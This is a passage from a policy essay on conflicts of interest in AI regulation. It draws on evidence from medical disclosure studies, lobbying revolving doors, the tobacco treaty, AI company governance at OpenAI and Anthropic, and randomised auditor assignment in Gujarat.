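Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when people get feedback on the advice or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers knew the right answer almost exactly, and the people they advised, or the system imposing the penalties, could tell when advice fell outside the possible range. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a stake in the dispute. But the objection seems right for AI safety, where a developer can sincerely believe an optimistic reading of an ambiguous test.

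Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again, with advisers who had to worry about their reputations. They also concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that disclosure works much better when people can avoid the conflict. They asked advisers to help strangers guess how many dots on a large grid were filled in. When the advisers couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired as before: their advice was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 when the conflict stayed hidden. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. With no disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted scheme, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The share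 of people who ended up with a correct estimate rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, disclosure reduced the share choosing the conflicted scheme from 39% to 16%.

A developer that tells a regulator a test is unnecessary is like the advisers in the first dots experiment, because it can't give up its interest in its own profits. The regulator already knows about that interest, so a formal disclosure would add little. An official who could sell shares, or an assessor who could turn down a consulting fee, is more like the advisers who had a choice. Having to disclose the conflict might be enough to make them avoid it. But the sums in these experiments were tiny. David Sacks's filings listed hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, and having to file them did not make him sell them all.

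The comparison is also too pessimistic in some ways. The participants were anonymous and met for about an hour, whereas a regulator deals with the same few companies for years and can check some of what they say and ask their rivals.

### What doctors do with disclosures

Doctors might make better use of a warning than students guessing the value of a jar, because they have more expertise. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a randomised study from 2012 in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this with 269 internal medicine specialists. Each doctor read summaries of three trials of invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or mentioned no funder. Among equally rigorous trials, doctors found the company-funded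 ones less credible and were less willing to act on them. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high for a company-funded trial as for an NIH-funded one.

These doctors did use the information, but crudely, because they marked down good company-funded trials along with bad ones. The Incidental Economist points out that this could still be rational. Drug companies have sometimes withheld data or left unfavorable results unpublished, and a reader can't detect that from a summary.

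Other trials have found little or no effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists rate a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Those whose version disclosed company funding rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 on average, and the others rated it at 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results at 8 out of 10 on average. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), a randomised trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

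The difference may come from the studies' designs. Each of Kesselheim's doctors read three summaries with different funders, which would have made the funding easier to notice. A regulator reading one safety report at a time is more like the Dutch psychiatrists.

Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, makers of drugs and medical devices in the United States must report payments of more than $10 each or $100 a year to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), a systematic review, concluded that there was no evidence yet that mandatory disclosure was effective. The review came out only a few years after the payments became public, so its conclusion does not show that the law failed.

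These results suggest that just telling a regulator that an AI developer paid for a safety assessment won't help much. The regulator may ignore the disclosure or discount a sound assessment, and either way won't learn whether the tests were any good. Kesselheim and colleagues thought financial disclosure mattered less than full reporting of results, open protocols and independent review of the outcomes. The AI equivalent would be to publish the test plan and all the results. Doctors can often compare several trials of the same drug, but a new AI model may have had only one or two outside assessments, so a regulator who discounts those has little else to consult.

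### Limits on drug salespeople

The strongest evidence for the rules comes from hospitals that restricted "detailing", drug companies' sales visits to doctors. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 academic medical centres in five states that adopted such policies between 2006 and 2012. Using data on more than 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drug, they compared prescribing by 2,126 doctors at these centres with prescribing by 24,593 similar doctors not covered by such a policy, before and after the policies began.

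Before the policies, a drug that salespeople promoted averaged 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of that share. The share of drugs that salespeople didn't promote rose by 0.84 points.

The average change was modest, but results differed widely between centres. Eleven of the 19 centres restricted gifts, limited salespeople's access to the buildings and set up enforcement. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those 11, but at only one of the other eight, which each lacked at least one of these measures.

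The centres chose their own policies, so those with the fullest rules may also have had staff who were already more sceptical of drug companies. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (2026), a review of the field, describes the study as showing a direct causal link. Larkin and colleagues themselves refer only to an association, though their matched comparison group makes a causal reading plausible. The review also notes that companies now combine personal visits with digital marketing, which a rule about entering a building wouldn't stop.

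US ethics rules restrict gifts to federal officials and have some enforcement, but they put few limits on meetings with companies. In that respect they resemble the policies at the centres where little changed. If the same pattern holds for AI developers, tightening the $20 gift limit would achieve less than controlling when and how developers can meet the officials who write their rules.

A doctor who never meets a salesperson can still read about a drug in medical journals, but an AI regulator that stops meeting developers may lose its main source of information about unreleased models. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns*, Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley cautioned against restricting contact with companies without replacing the education about new drugs that companies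 provide. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* (2021), a systematic review, found that places with such restrictions adopted new medicines later and less often. This harms patients if the new drug is better than the old one, but otherwise saves money.

### Former officials and future jobs

Research on the revolving door gives good evidence of the problem that cooling-off periods address, but weaker evidence that they solve it.

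Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by an average of 24% and did not recover. The fall was larger when the senator had been more senior. The departure should have made little difference if clients had been paying for the lobbyist's knowledge of policy or procedure, which had not changed. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found the same sharp fall in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. This makes it less likely that revenue fell because senators leave when their influence is already fading.

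The study measures what clients will pay for a connection, not how the connection affects legislation. It also implies that connections keep their value for as long as the lobbyist's former employer stays in office, so a one- or two-year lobbying ban delays the sale of access but does not end it.

Former officials can also join lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that when former congressional officials did this, the firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20%. The officials may have broken no law, since advice behind the scenes doesn't require registration, but clients seem to have valued the advice.

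The restrictions have not stopped people from leaving Congress to lobby either. According to LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* (2026), 866 members and staff did so in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. The previous record was 777, in 2007, before a new law made such moves harder. The number usually rises after a presidential election, and most of these moves were probably legal, so the record is evidence of strong demand for these lobbyists more than of people breaking the rules.

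Regulators may also change how they work because they hope for an industry job. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for signs of this in payroll data on 22 million federal employees. Some post-employment restrictions apply only above a certain base salary, and an unusual number of employees earned just below it, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials appear to have been willing to give up higher pay to avoid restrictions on later industry jobs.

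This shows that the restrictions matter to officials, but it doesn't show directly that hopes of a job make them lenient. The economists used simulations to examine that. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary from the business school, reports that removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) explains the usual objection to tighter rules, which is that they could keep talented people out of government. In the simulations, tightening the rules reduced the supply of labour to government by only 0.14%.

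Other evidence suggests that hopes of a private job can make officials tougher. In a 2015 article, Ed deHaan and colleagues studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively. A likely reason is that a strong record in court impresses future employers. Private jobs also raise a concern about who stays in office. Egerod's *The Lure of the Private Sector* reports that senators are more likely to leave for private jobs when similar former senators are doing well as lobbyists, and that this effect is strongest among the Senate's policy specialists.

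An AI regulator could face either incentive. A developer that wants a good safety team may prefer to hire an examiner who found serious faults in its models, while one that wants easier treatment from Washington may prefer a former official who still has friends at the agency. Cooling-off periods mostly affect the second kind of hire, which is a point in their favour. But the estimate that the government would lose few workers under tighter rules is an average over the whole federal workforce, most of whom will never get an offer from a frontier developer. The few people who can test these models have much better outside options, so a long ban could deter a much larger share of them.

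Thompson adds that these rules could make other reforms easier to pass by weakening the ties between former and current officials, an effect such studies don't measure. Former officials who profit from their contacts, and current ones who expect to do so later, share an interest in preserving that system of access.

### Votes on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. Many of the experts have worked for drug companies. The votes are public, so researchers can check whether these ties affect how the experts vote.

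Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% of committee members were told to step aside or chose to. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug under review, but it wouldn't have changed which side won at any meeting. This suggests that stricter recusal would have had little effect on the advice the FDA received, but the study could not show whether members with conflicts had persuaded their colleagues before the vote.

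Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of nearly 1,400 committee members over 15 years found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for members without ties. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such bias.

That second result may be the more useful one for AI. If it also holds there, an assessor who depends on a single developer is more worrying than one who works with several competing developers. An ethics officer who only counted ties would conclude the opposite, because the second assessor has more conflicts to disclose.

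Recusal would work very differently on the president's science council. The FDA's committees included many members without conflicts, so excluding the others did not change the outcomes. Nearly all the science council's original members have a stake in AI. They can also shape the council's report on AI risk by choosing what to leave out, whereas FDA committee members vote on a single drug.

### Which rules changed behaviour

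Few studies directly compare two kinds of rule. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* cites one high-quality study in which gift restrictions reduced doctors' use of new drugs more than disclosure policies did. This fits the rest of the medical evidence. Disclosure relies on somebody else to react to a gift that might sway the doctor, while a ban removes the gift.

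Bans also fail when nobody applies them. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at two leading Californian universities could describe their institutions' conflict policies. France tried to control what salespeople said to doctors through a charter adopted in 2004, but its national health authority later judged the charter ineffective, partly because the visits were hard to supervise. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a rule about what developers may say in private meetings. A rule about which meetings may take place and who must attend would be easier to enforce.

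Disclosure may have benefits that experiments are too short to measure. Thompson, drawing on research in developing countries, writes that these benefits may appear only in the long term, and that disclosure is one of the few anti-corruption reforms that don't fade after early success. In some cases, officials improved their conduct merely because someone had filed a public-records request. California's law exempts developers' summaries of their internal risks from such requests, so outsiders can't use them to apply the same pressure.

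The hospital policies and the disclosure of avoidable conflicts changed behaviour most clearly, and both applied to people who could refuse a gift, a visit or a payment and still do their jobs. An official can also sell shares and still do the job, but a regulator that needs developers' knowledge can't so easily refuse to deal with them.

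## Can conflict-of-interest rules be extended from officials to companies?

Three existing sets of rules try to deal with the interests of an organisation, such as a developer's interest in its profits, rather than those of an official. Medical institutions look for conflicts in their own finances as well as in their employees'. Governments that joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty have promised to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. Company law gives directors duties of loyalty, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to widen so that their directors serve humanity as well as investors. The tobacco rules have the most to offer AI regulation, mainly because they bind governments rather than relying on companies to police themselves.

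### Conflicts within medical institutions

A hospital or university has an institutional conflict of interest when its own finances, or those of its leaders, could bias decisions about the work it exists to do. As with individuals, the conflict exists even if no decision is actually biased. The fullest account is *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. It gives the example of a dean who owns a large stake in a medical device company and could favour that company when assigning laboratory space or promoting staff.

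In 2005, reporters revealed that the Cleveland Clinic and its chief executive had undisclosed financial interests in a company whose heart-surgery device the clinic's surgeons used and promoted. The National Academies also describe how Amgen, which made epoetin, a drug that raises haemoglobin, was the main sponsor of a National Kidney Foundation project that wrote treatment guidelines. The project recommended a higher haemoglobin target, which would have required larger doses of the drug. A standards body that got most of its money from AI developers would face a similar conflict when deciding how much testing a model needs.

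Many medical organisations can't easily do without such money. The American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42% of its 2006–07 budget to come from drug companies. It calculated that refusing all industry funding would raise each member's annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000. The Society of General Internal Medicine instead capped outside funding at 33% of its operating budget, with no more than 10% from all health-care companies together and 5% from any one company. It also refused company money for projects on particular diseases or drugs, because it thought companies gave such money mainly to promote their products.

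In 2008, two academic associations recommended that universities separate the people who manage investments from those who oversee research. They also recommended that an institution with a financial stake in the outcome of a study on human subjects not run the study unless it has a compelling reason. The institution could also sell the stake or ask another institution's ethics board to review the work.

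In a survey of academic medical centres, only 38% of those that replied had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests, and another 37% were developing one. The 1995 federal research rules deliberately left out institutional conflicts. The Institute of Medicine wanted the National Institutes of Health to add rules on them for the institutions it funds, but in 2011 the federal rules still addressed only individuals, according to AHLA's *Objectivity v. Commercialization*.

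The Institute also recommended that each governing board set up a standing committee on institutional conflicts. It said the committee should publish an annual report, and that its members should have no relevant conflicts and include at least one person from outside the institution. Some universities have such committees. The *Conflicts of Interest* policy at Washington University in St. Louis covers the chancellor, the deans and the chair of the university's institutional conflict committee.

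Even a good ethics committee belongs to the institution it is judging. Thompson (2007), in *Overcoming the Conflict of Interest in Congressional Ethics*, makes this objection about Congress, where ethics committees judge individual conflicts while having an institutional conflict themselves. Members need one another's cooperation, so they find it hard to judge each other severely. An accused member can also reply, as the Keating Five did, that everyone else does the same thing, which puts the judges' own conduct in question. The judges also know that the public will judge them, which can push them towards harshness or secrecy.

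These pressures would probably affect a company's board too. Directors work with the executives whose decisions they review, and a finding that a safety test was inadequate could embarrass the directors who had approved it. The Institute of Medicine accepts that no process inside an institution can be fully independent, but it prefers review by the governing board because trustees are further from daily financial pressure than managers. It also warns that institutional conflicts are easy to excuse, since the money often pays for worthwhile research or care.

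The White House accord relies on a similar arrangement, in which an independent committee of each developer's board receives the audit reports and oversees repairs. An outside member and a public annual report, as in the Institute's model, would make such a committee more useful. But a hospital's trustees are supposed to put patients and research ahead of income, whereas a company's directors usually have no equivalent duty to put safety ahead of profit. The medical rules therefore suit the organisations around developers, such as universities, professional societies and standards bodies, better than the developers themselves. For example, a university can cap the share of its AI research budget that comes from developers, but a developer can't do the same with its income from selling AI.

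### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control instead requires member governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the members agreed on detailed recommendations in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, but each country decides how far its own law allows it to follow them. The United States has never ratified the treaty.

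The guidelines assume a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health, because tobacco is addictive and kills people who use it as the manufacturer intends. Under the guidelines, officials should therefore deal with tobacco companies "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate them. They should hold any meetings in public where possible and disclose the records.

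Governments should also refuse any policy that the industry drafted or helped draft, and any voluntary code it offers as a substitute for binding law. Nobody employed by the industry should belong to a government committee or advisory group that sets or carries out health policy. The industry must hand over information, including its spending on lobbying and political contributions, and should face penalties if the information is false.

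Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules make up only part of this. Officials should sell any direct interests in tobacco companies and accept no gifts from them, with no exception like the American one for a $20 lunch. Those who work on tobacco policy should tell their institution if they plan to take a job in the industry within a set period after leaving. Governments should ban the industry's political contributions or require full disclosure of them, depending on what their constitutions allow.

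Most of these rules differ from section 208, the US conflict-of-interest statute, mainly in that they apply even when no official has a personal stake. An honest official who owns no shares in a cigarette company still shouldn't let it write a regulation, because the company's own interest is enough to justify prohibiting this.

### How countries have applied it

Most countries have done much less than the guidelines recommend. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared 24 of the recommendations with the laws, codes and official reports of 155 countries. It found that countries had implemented 16% of the recommendations overall, even counting those they had acted on only in part. Most of that came from general rules on conflicts of interest, lobbying or political finance that already existed. Measures that countries introduced because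 of the treaty usually covered only the health ministry. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because many governments reported poorly and few answered the researchers' questions.

The European Commission is an example of this unevenness. Its health department automatically publishes details of all its meetings with the tobacco industry, which the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, praised in 2016. But the Ombudsman's *Lack of transparency in Commission meetings with tobacco lobbyists is maladministration* (2023) criticised the Commission for failing to ensure that its other departments were equally open, or that they checked whether each meeting was necessary.

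Tobacco companies have taken advantage of such gaps. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying standardised cigarette packaging by three years and copied their explanation from text that lobbyists had given them. Denmark's parliament invited the industry to comment on a draft law, and a proposed limit on cigarette length was then dropped. Uganda has put Article 5.3 into its own law, but in 2025 a parliamentary committee still invited British American Tobacco's local company to advise on tobacco taxes. These cases come from the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), which scores 100 countries on how well they resist the industry. Of the 90 countries with an earlier score, 46 had got worse and 34 had improved.

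Civil society groups that support tobacco control produce the scores, so they are not neutral. The index also partly reflects the policies that governments choose, which makes it hard to test whether keeping the industry away leads to better policy. For example, New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd in two years, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of the country's smokefree generation laws among the main reasons.

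In *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used an earlier edition of the index and found that, across 30 countries, more interference was associated with weaker tobacco controls and more smoking. This is consistent with Article 5.3 working, but a government determined to reduce smoking would probably both avoid the industry and pass strict laws, so the correlation doesn't show that avoiding the industry made the laws stricter.

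The best evidence of specific effects comes from India, where states have adopted their own versions. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, held discussions with 258 officials and members of civil society in 17 states. In some states the committee meant to oversee the policy had never met, and many officials outside the health department didn't know the policy existed. Participants from two states said the industry had stopped openly approaching senior health officials but now went to junior ones. In another state, it often went straight to elected politicians.

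Yet the rules did end some relationships. Eight states had dealt with violations, usually by writing to a public body that had accepted tobacco money, and in most cases the body ended the arrangement. Tamil Nadu stopped a tobacco company from supporting a spelling competition in government schools, and Meghalaya stopped a university from accepting research funding. One state allowed industry representatives to approach its health department only through two senior officials. Most of this evidence comes from the participants' own accounts, and the states had no systematic way of monitoring the industry. The accounts suggest that a government can cut off gifts and partnerships fairly easily, but that companies will shift their lobbying to whoever the rules don't cover.

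Campaigners often cite Article 5.3 as a model for regulating alcohol, food and fossil fuels. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone*, point out that despite this reputation, there is limited evidence that it works at the national level. They think it has succeeded mostly in persuading people that the tobacco industry has a basic conflict of interest with public health, while the rules for managing that conflict remain underdeveloped. Officials outside health ministries tend to find the approach strange because in their other work they are expected to consult the industries they regulate.

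### An AI version

Birhane and colleagues want AI regulation to learn from tobacco control. They endorse separating public from private interests, binding rules for contact between government and industry, and declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making. They also admit that similar efforts against other industries have often fallen short. A version of Article 5.3 for frontier developers might look like this:

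| Tobacco guideline | AI equivalent | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| Limit meetings and make them transparent | Officials publish a log of contacts with developers about safety rules, with any wording the developers proposed | Negotiations over SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| No industry drafting | Officials write the text; developers submit evidence and comments in public | Edits by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to the federal framework |
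| No industry seats | Developers' staff may testify to advisory bodies but not join them | The president's science council |
| No voluntary code in place of law | Governments may welcome developers' pledges but not treat them as a substitute for binding rules | The White House accord |
| Ban or disclose political contributions | Fuller disclosure, since US courts protect independent election spending | AI super PACs |

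These rules would cover some of the influence that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules miss. When a newspaper asked who had requested individual changes to SB 53, the senator's staff couldn't say. A log would have shown much of this. A log requirement would be compatible with the First Amendment because it binds only officials. It would have to cover legislators, governors and the White House as well as any AI regulator. Otherwise developers could take their requests elsewhere, as tobacco companies have done. The biggest change to the RAISE Act came from the governor's office, which a rule for New York's new AI regulator would not have covered.

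Developers have two good objections to copying the tobacco rules. The first is that an AI regulator needs their knowledge. A health ministry can raise cigarette taxes or ban advertising without Philip Morris, but judging a safety test for an unreleased model requires help from the company that built it. Article 5.3 allows contact that is strictly necessary for regulation, but for frontier AI that exception could cover most current contact.

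This is a strong objection to limiting contact but a weaker one to the other rules. An engineer can explain a test to an advisory committee without being a voting member. A company can use a public comment to warn that a draft is unworkable. Some information, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon, would have to stay confidential, but the log could still record the meeting and its subject. The tobacco guidelines make a similar exception for trade secrets.

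The ban on drafting is harder to apply. SB 53 relies on each developer to write its own safety framework, so a strict ban would forbid the law's basic method. A more practical version would let the company draft its own procedures while officials decided what the procedures had to achieve. Officials would also sometimes need precise technical wording from a developer, and publishing it under the company's name would probably do more good than concealing its source.

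The other objection is that a successful tobacco policy reduces cigarette sales, whereas a successful AI safety policy could increase sales of AI, because customers want reliable systems and a disaster would hurt the whole industry. Developers also employ many people who work on safety, and some have supported regulation. It would therefore be unreasonable to presume, as the tobacco guidelines do, that cooperation with the industry is most likely to harm the public.

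But a conflict of interest can matter even when it is reconcilable. A developer gains all the revenue from releasing a model early and would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Both the developer and the public therefore benefit from preventing disasters, but delaying a release for a particular test can be worthwhile for the public and not for the developer. This justifies public logs and keeping companies' employees off the bodies that decide, but not treating every meeting with a developer as a danger, which would probably lead a government to write worse rules.

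### Whom directors' conflict rules protect

Company law already has strict conflict-of-interest rules, but they aren't designed to protect the public. The directors of an ordinary American company owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Suppose a director of an AI developer also owns a data-centre business and votes for the developer to rent space there. Shareholders can challenge the deal, because the director may have accepted a bad price. But if the same director votes to loosen a safety threshold so that a profitable model can go on sale sooner, there is usually no conflict, because the director and the shareholders want the same thing and the director owes no duty of loyalty to the people the model might harm.

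Anthropic has tried to change this by becoming a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the law gives the affected public no right to sue. Shareholders can sue, but courts generally defer to directors who decide carefully and have no personal conflict.

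### Who can enforce a mission?

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no claim on its profits. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect three of the company's five directors, a power that was phased in. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. An investor who wanted a model released sooner would have to persuade a board with a majority chosen by people outside the company.

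It is much less clear who could act if the trustees neglected safety. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if a trustee fails them. Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to specify who can enforce it. The agreement isn't public, but according to Anthropic's legal advisers it allows lawsuits by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but have little reason to sue trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable.

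Investors may also be able to remove the trust's protection. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on a "kill switch" that reportedly lets a large enough majority of investors remove the people who guard Anthropic's mission. The trust would then be an obstacle to a single impatient investor, but not to such a majority acting together.

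OpenAI's public duty has a firmer legal basis because the company began as a charity. A nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to serve its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can enforce that duty. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. OpenAI agreed that the business's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

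That commitment comes closer than Anthropic's trust to a duty the public can enforce, since an elected official can act on the public's behalf, though members of the public generally can't enforce it themselves. Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI's early work, sued in 2024 and accused it of abandoning its mission. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita used the case to show how difficult such claims are. OpenAI's founding promises were vague and let the board decide when they applied, and little was publicly known about its internal decisions. Attorneys general have the clearest right to sue, but Tallarita thinks they are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. A more detailed contract wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can specify in advance when a board should dismiss its chief executive or delay a model.

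Tallarita's remedy is to give outsiders both the legal power to enforce a safety mission and a strong incentive to use it, although he concedes that the design problem may have no solution. Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that guardians whom nobody can remove will overreach. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits and divestment by American state pension funds followed, and Unilever eventually arranged for the sales to continue. Fried and Reiter think the board hurt investors without achieving its aim.

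This is a fair warning about asking a few private trustees to decide what humanity needs. But it is also an argument for public regulation, since voters can replace a government that gets the balance wrong but can't replace the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Can investors corrupt a mission?

OpenAI in 2023 fits Lessig's idea of dependence corruption fairly well. It had given the final say to a nonprofit board with no duty to investors, and it told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". In November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion earlier that year, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. The board had the legal authority, but the company couldn't function without its staff and Microsoft, its main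 supplier of money and computing power.

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a similar process in public companies, which they called "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike the pollution but know that one vote won't decide the sale, so many accept the higher price. Expecting this, directors who want to keep their jobs increase pollution themselves before any bidder appears. Founders can guard against this by taking power away from shareholders, as both AI companies did.

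*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these safeguards don't account for others who gain from growth. Staff who hold equity want its value to rise, and large technology companies both invest in developers and sell them computing power. AI developers depend on these groups more than most companies do because skilled researchers and advanced chips are scarce. A trust or nonprofit can limit what shareholders vote for, but it can't force researchers to stay or a cloud company to keep supplying chips.

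This may not have been corruption. OpenAI's employees may have sincerely believed that Altman served the mission better than the board did. Fried and Reiter argue that the attempted dismissal weakened the mission, since several prominent safety researchers later left. The episode shows that the board depended on people it was meant to be independent of, but not that their influence made OpenAI worse at benefiting humanity.

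Lessig's definition is harder to apply to Anthropic. If investors have always had a way to remove the guardians of its mission, then the company was meant to depend on them to some extent. The company also said that it made its biggest retreat, dropping its promise to pause, because it worried about less careful rivals. Competition for money, staff and customers probably makes that worry more pressing, but no public evidence shows that investors asked for the change. In Newhouse's view, a company may change its purpose, so critics who object that Anthropic changed its policy also need to show that the new one is unsafe.

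### The statement against Anthropic and the training delay

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement making roughly that case, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by late November. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the abandoned promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

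Twelve days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and there is no evidence that the statement prompted it.

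The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the drift theory, in which a company always chooses revenue when it conflicts with safety. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and postponing its next model could have made the company less attractive to investors. But the delay will probably do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

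That estimate comes from a model of AI progress and measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than the estimated three days. The statement's critics can fairly say that a company indifferent to safety wouldn't have stopped at all. Its signatories can reply that a six-week delay at a time the company chose is a much smaller commitment than the promise to pause that the company dropped in February.

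The two sides disagree about Anthropic's character, which outsiders can't observe directly, but its authority over the delay is easier to establish. Anthropic decided when to stop and what counts as enough improvement, and it can start training in January whether or not outside experts agree that the model will be safe. The trustees may be able to object through the directors they elect. The people who signed the statement have no legal standing to object, and neither company law nor any conflict-of-interest rule would give them that standing.

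## What would reduce regulators' dependence on developers?

Regulators and legislators would depend less on AI developers if they could get elsewhere what developers give them. As Thompson argues, a reform that only removes a corrupting influence leaves the institution short of something it needs. In AI policy, developers and their investors supply safety checks, technical expertise, many of the people officials hear from, and campaign money. Governments have tried other ways of getting each of these, mostly in other fields. These alternatives all cost money and make the institution depend on somebody new.

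### Assigning auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about independent checking comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

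Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the board. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
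3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

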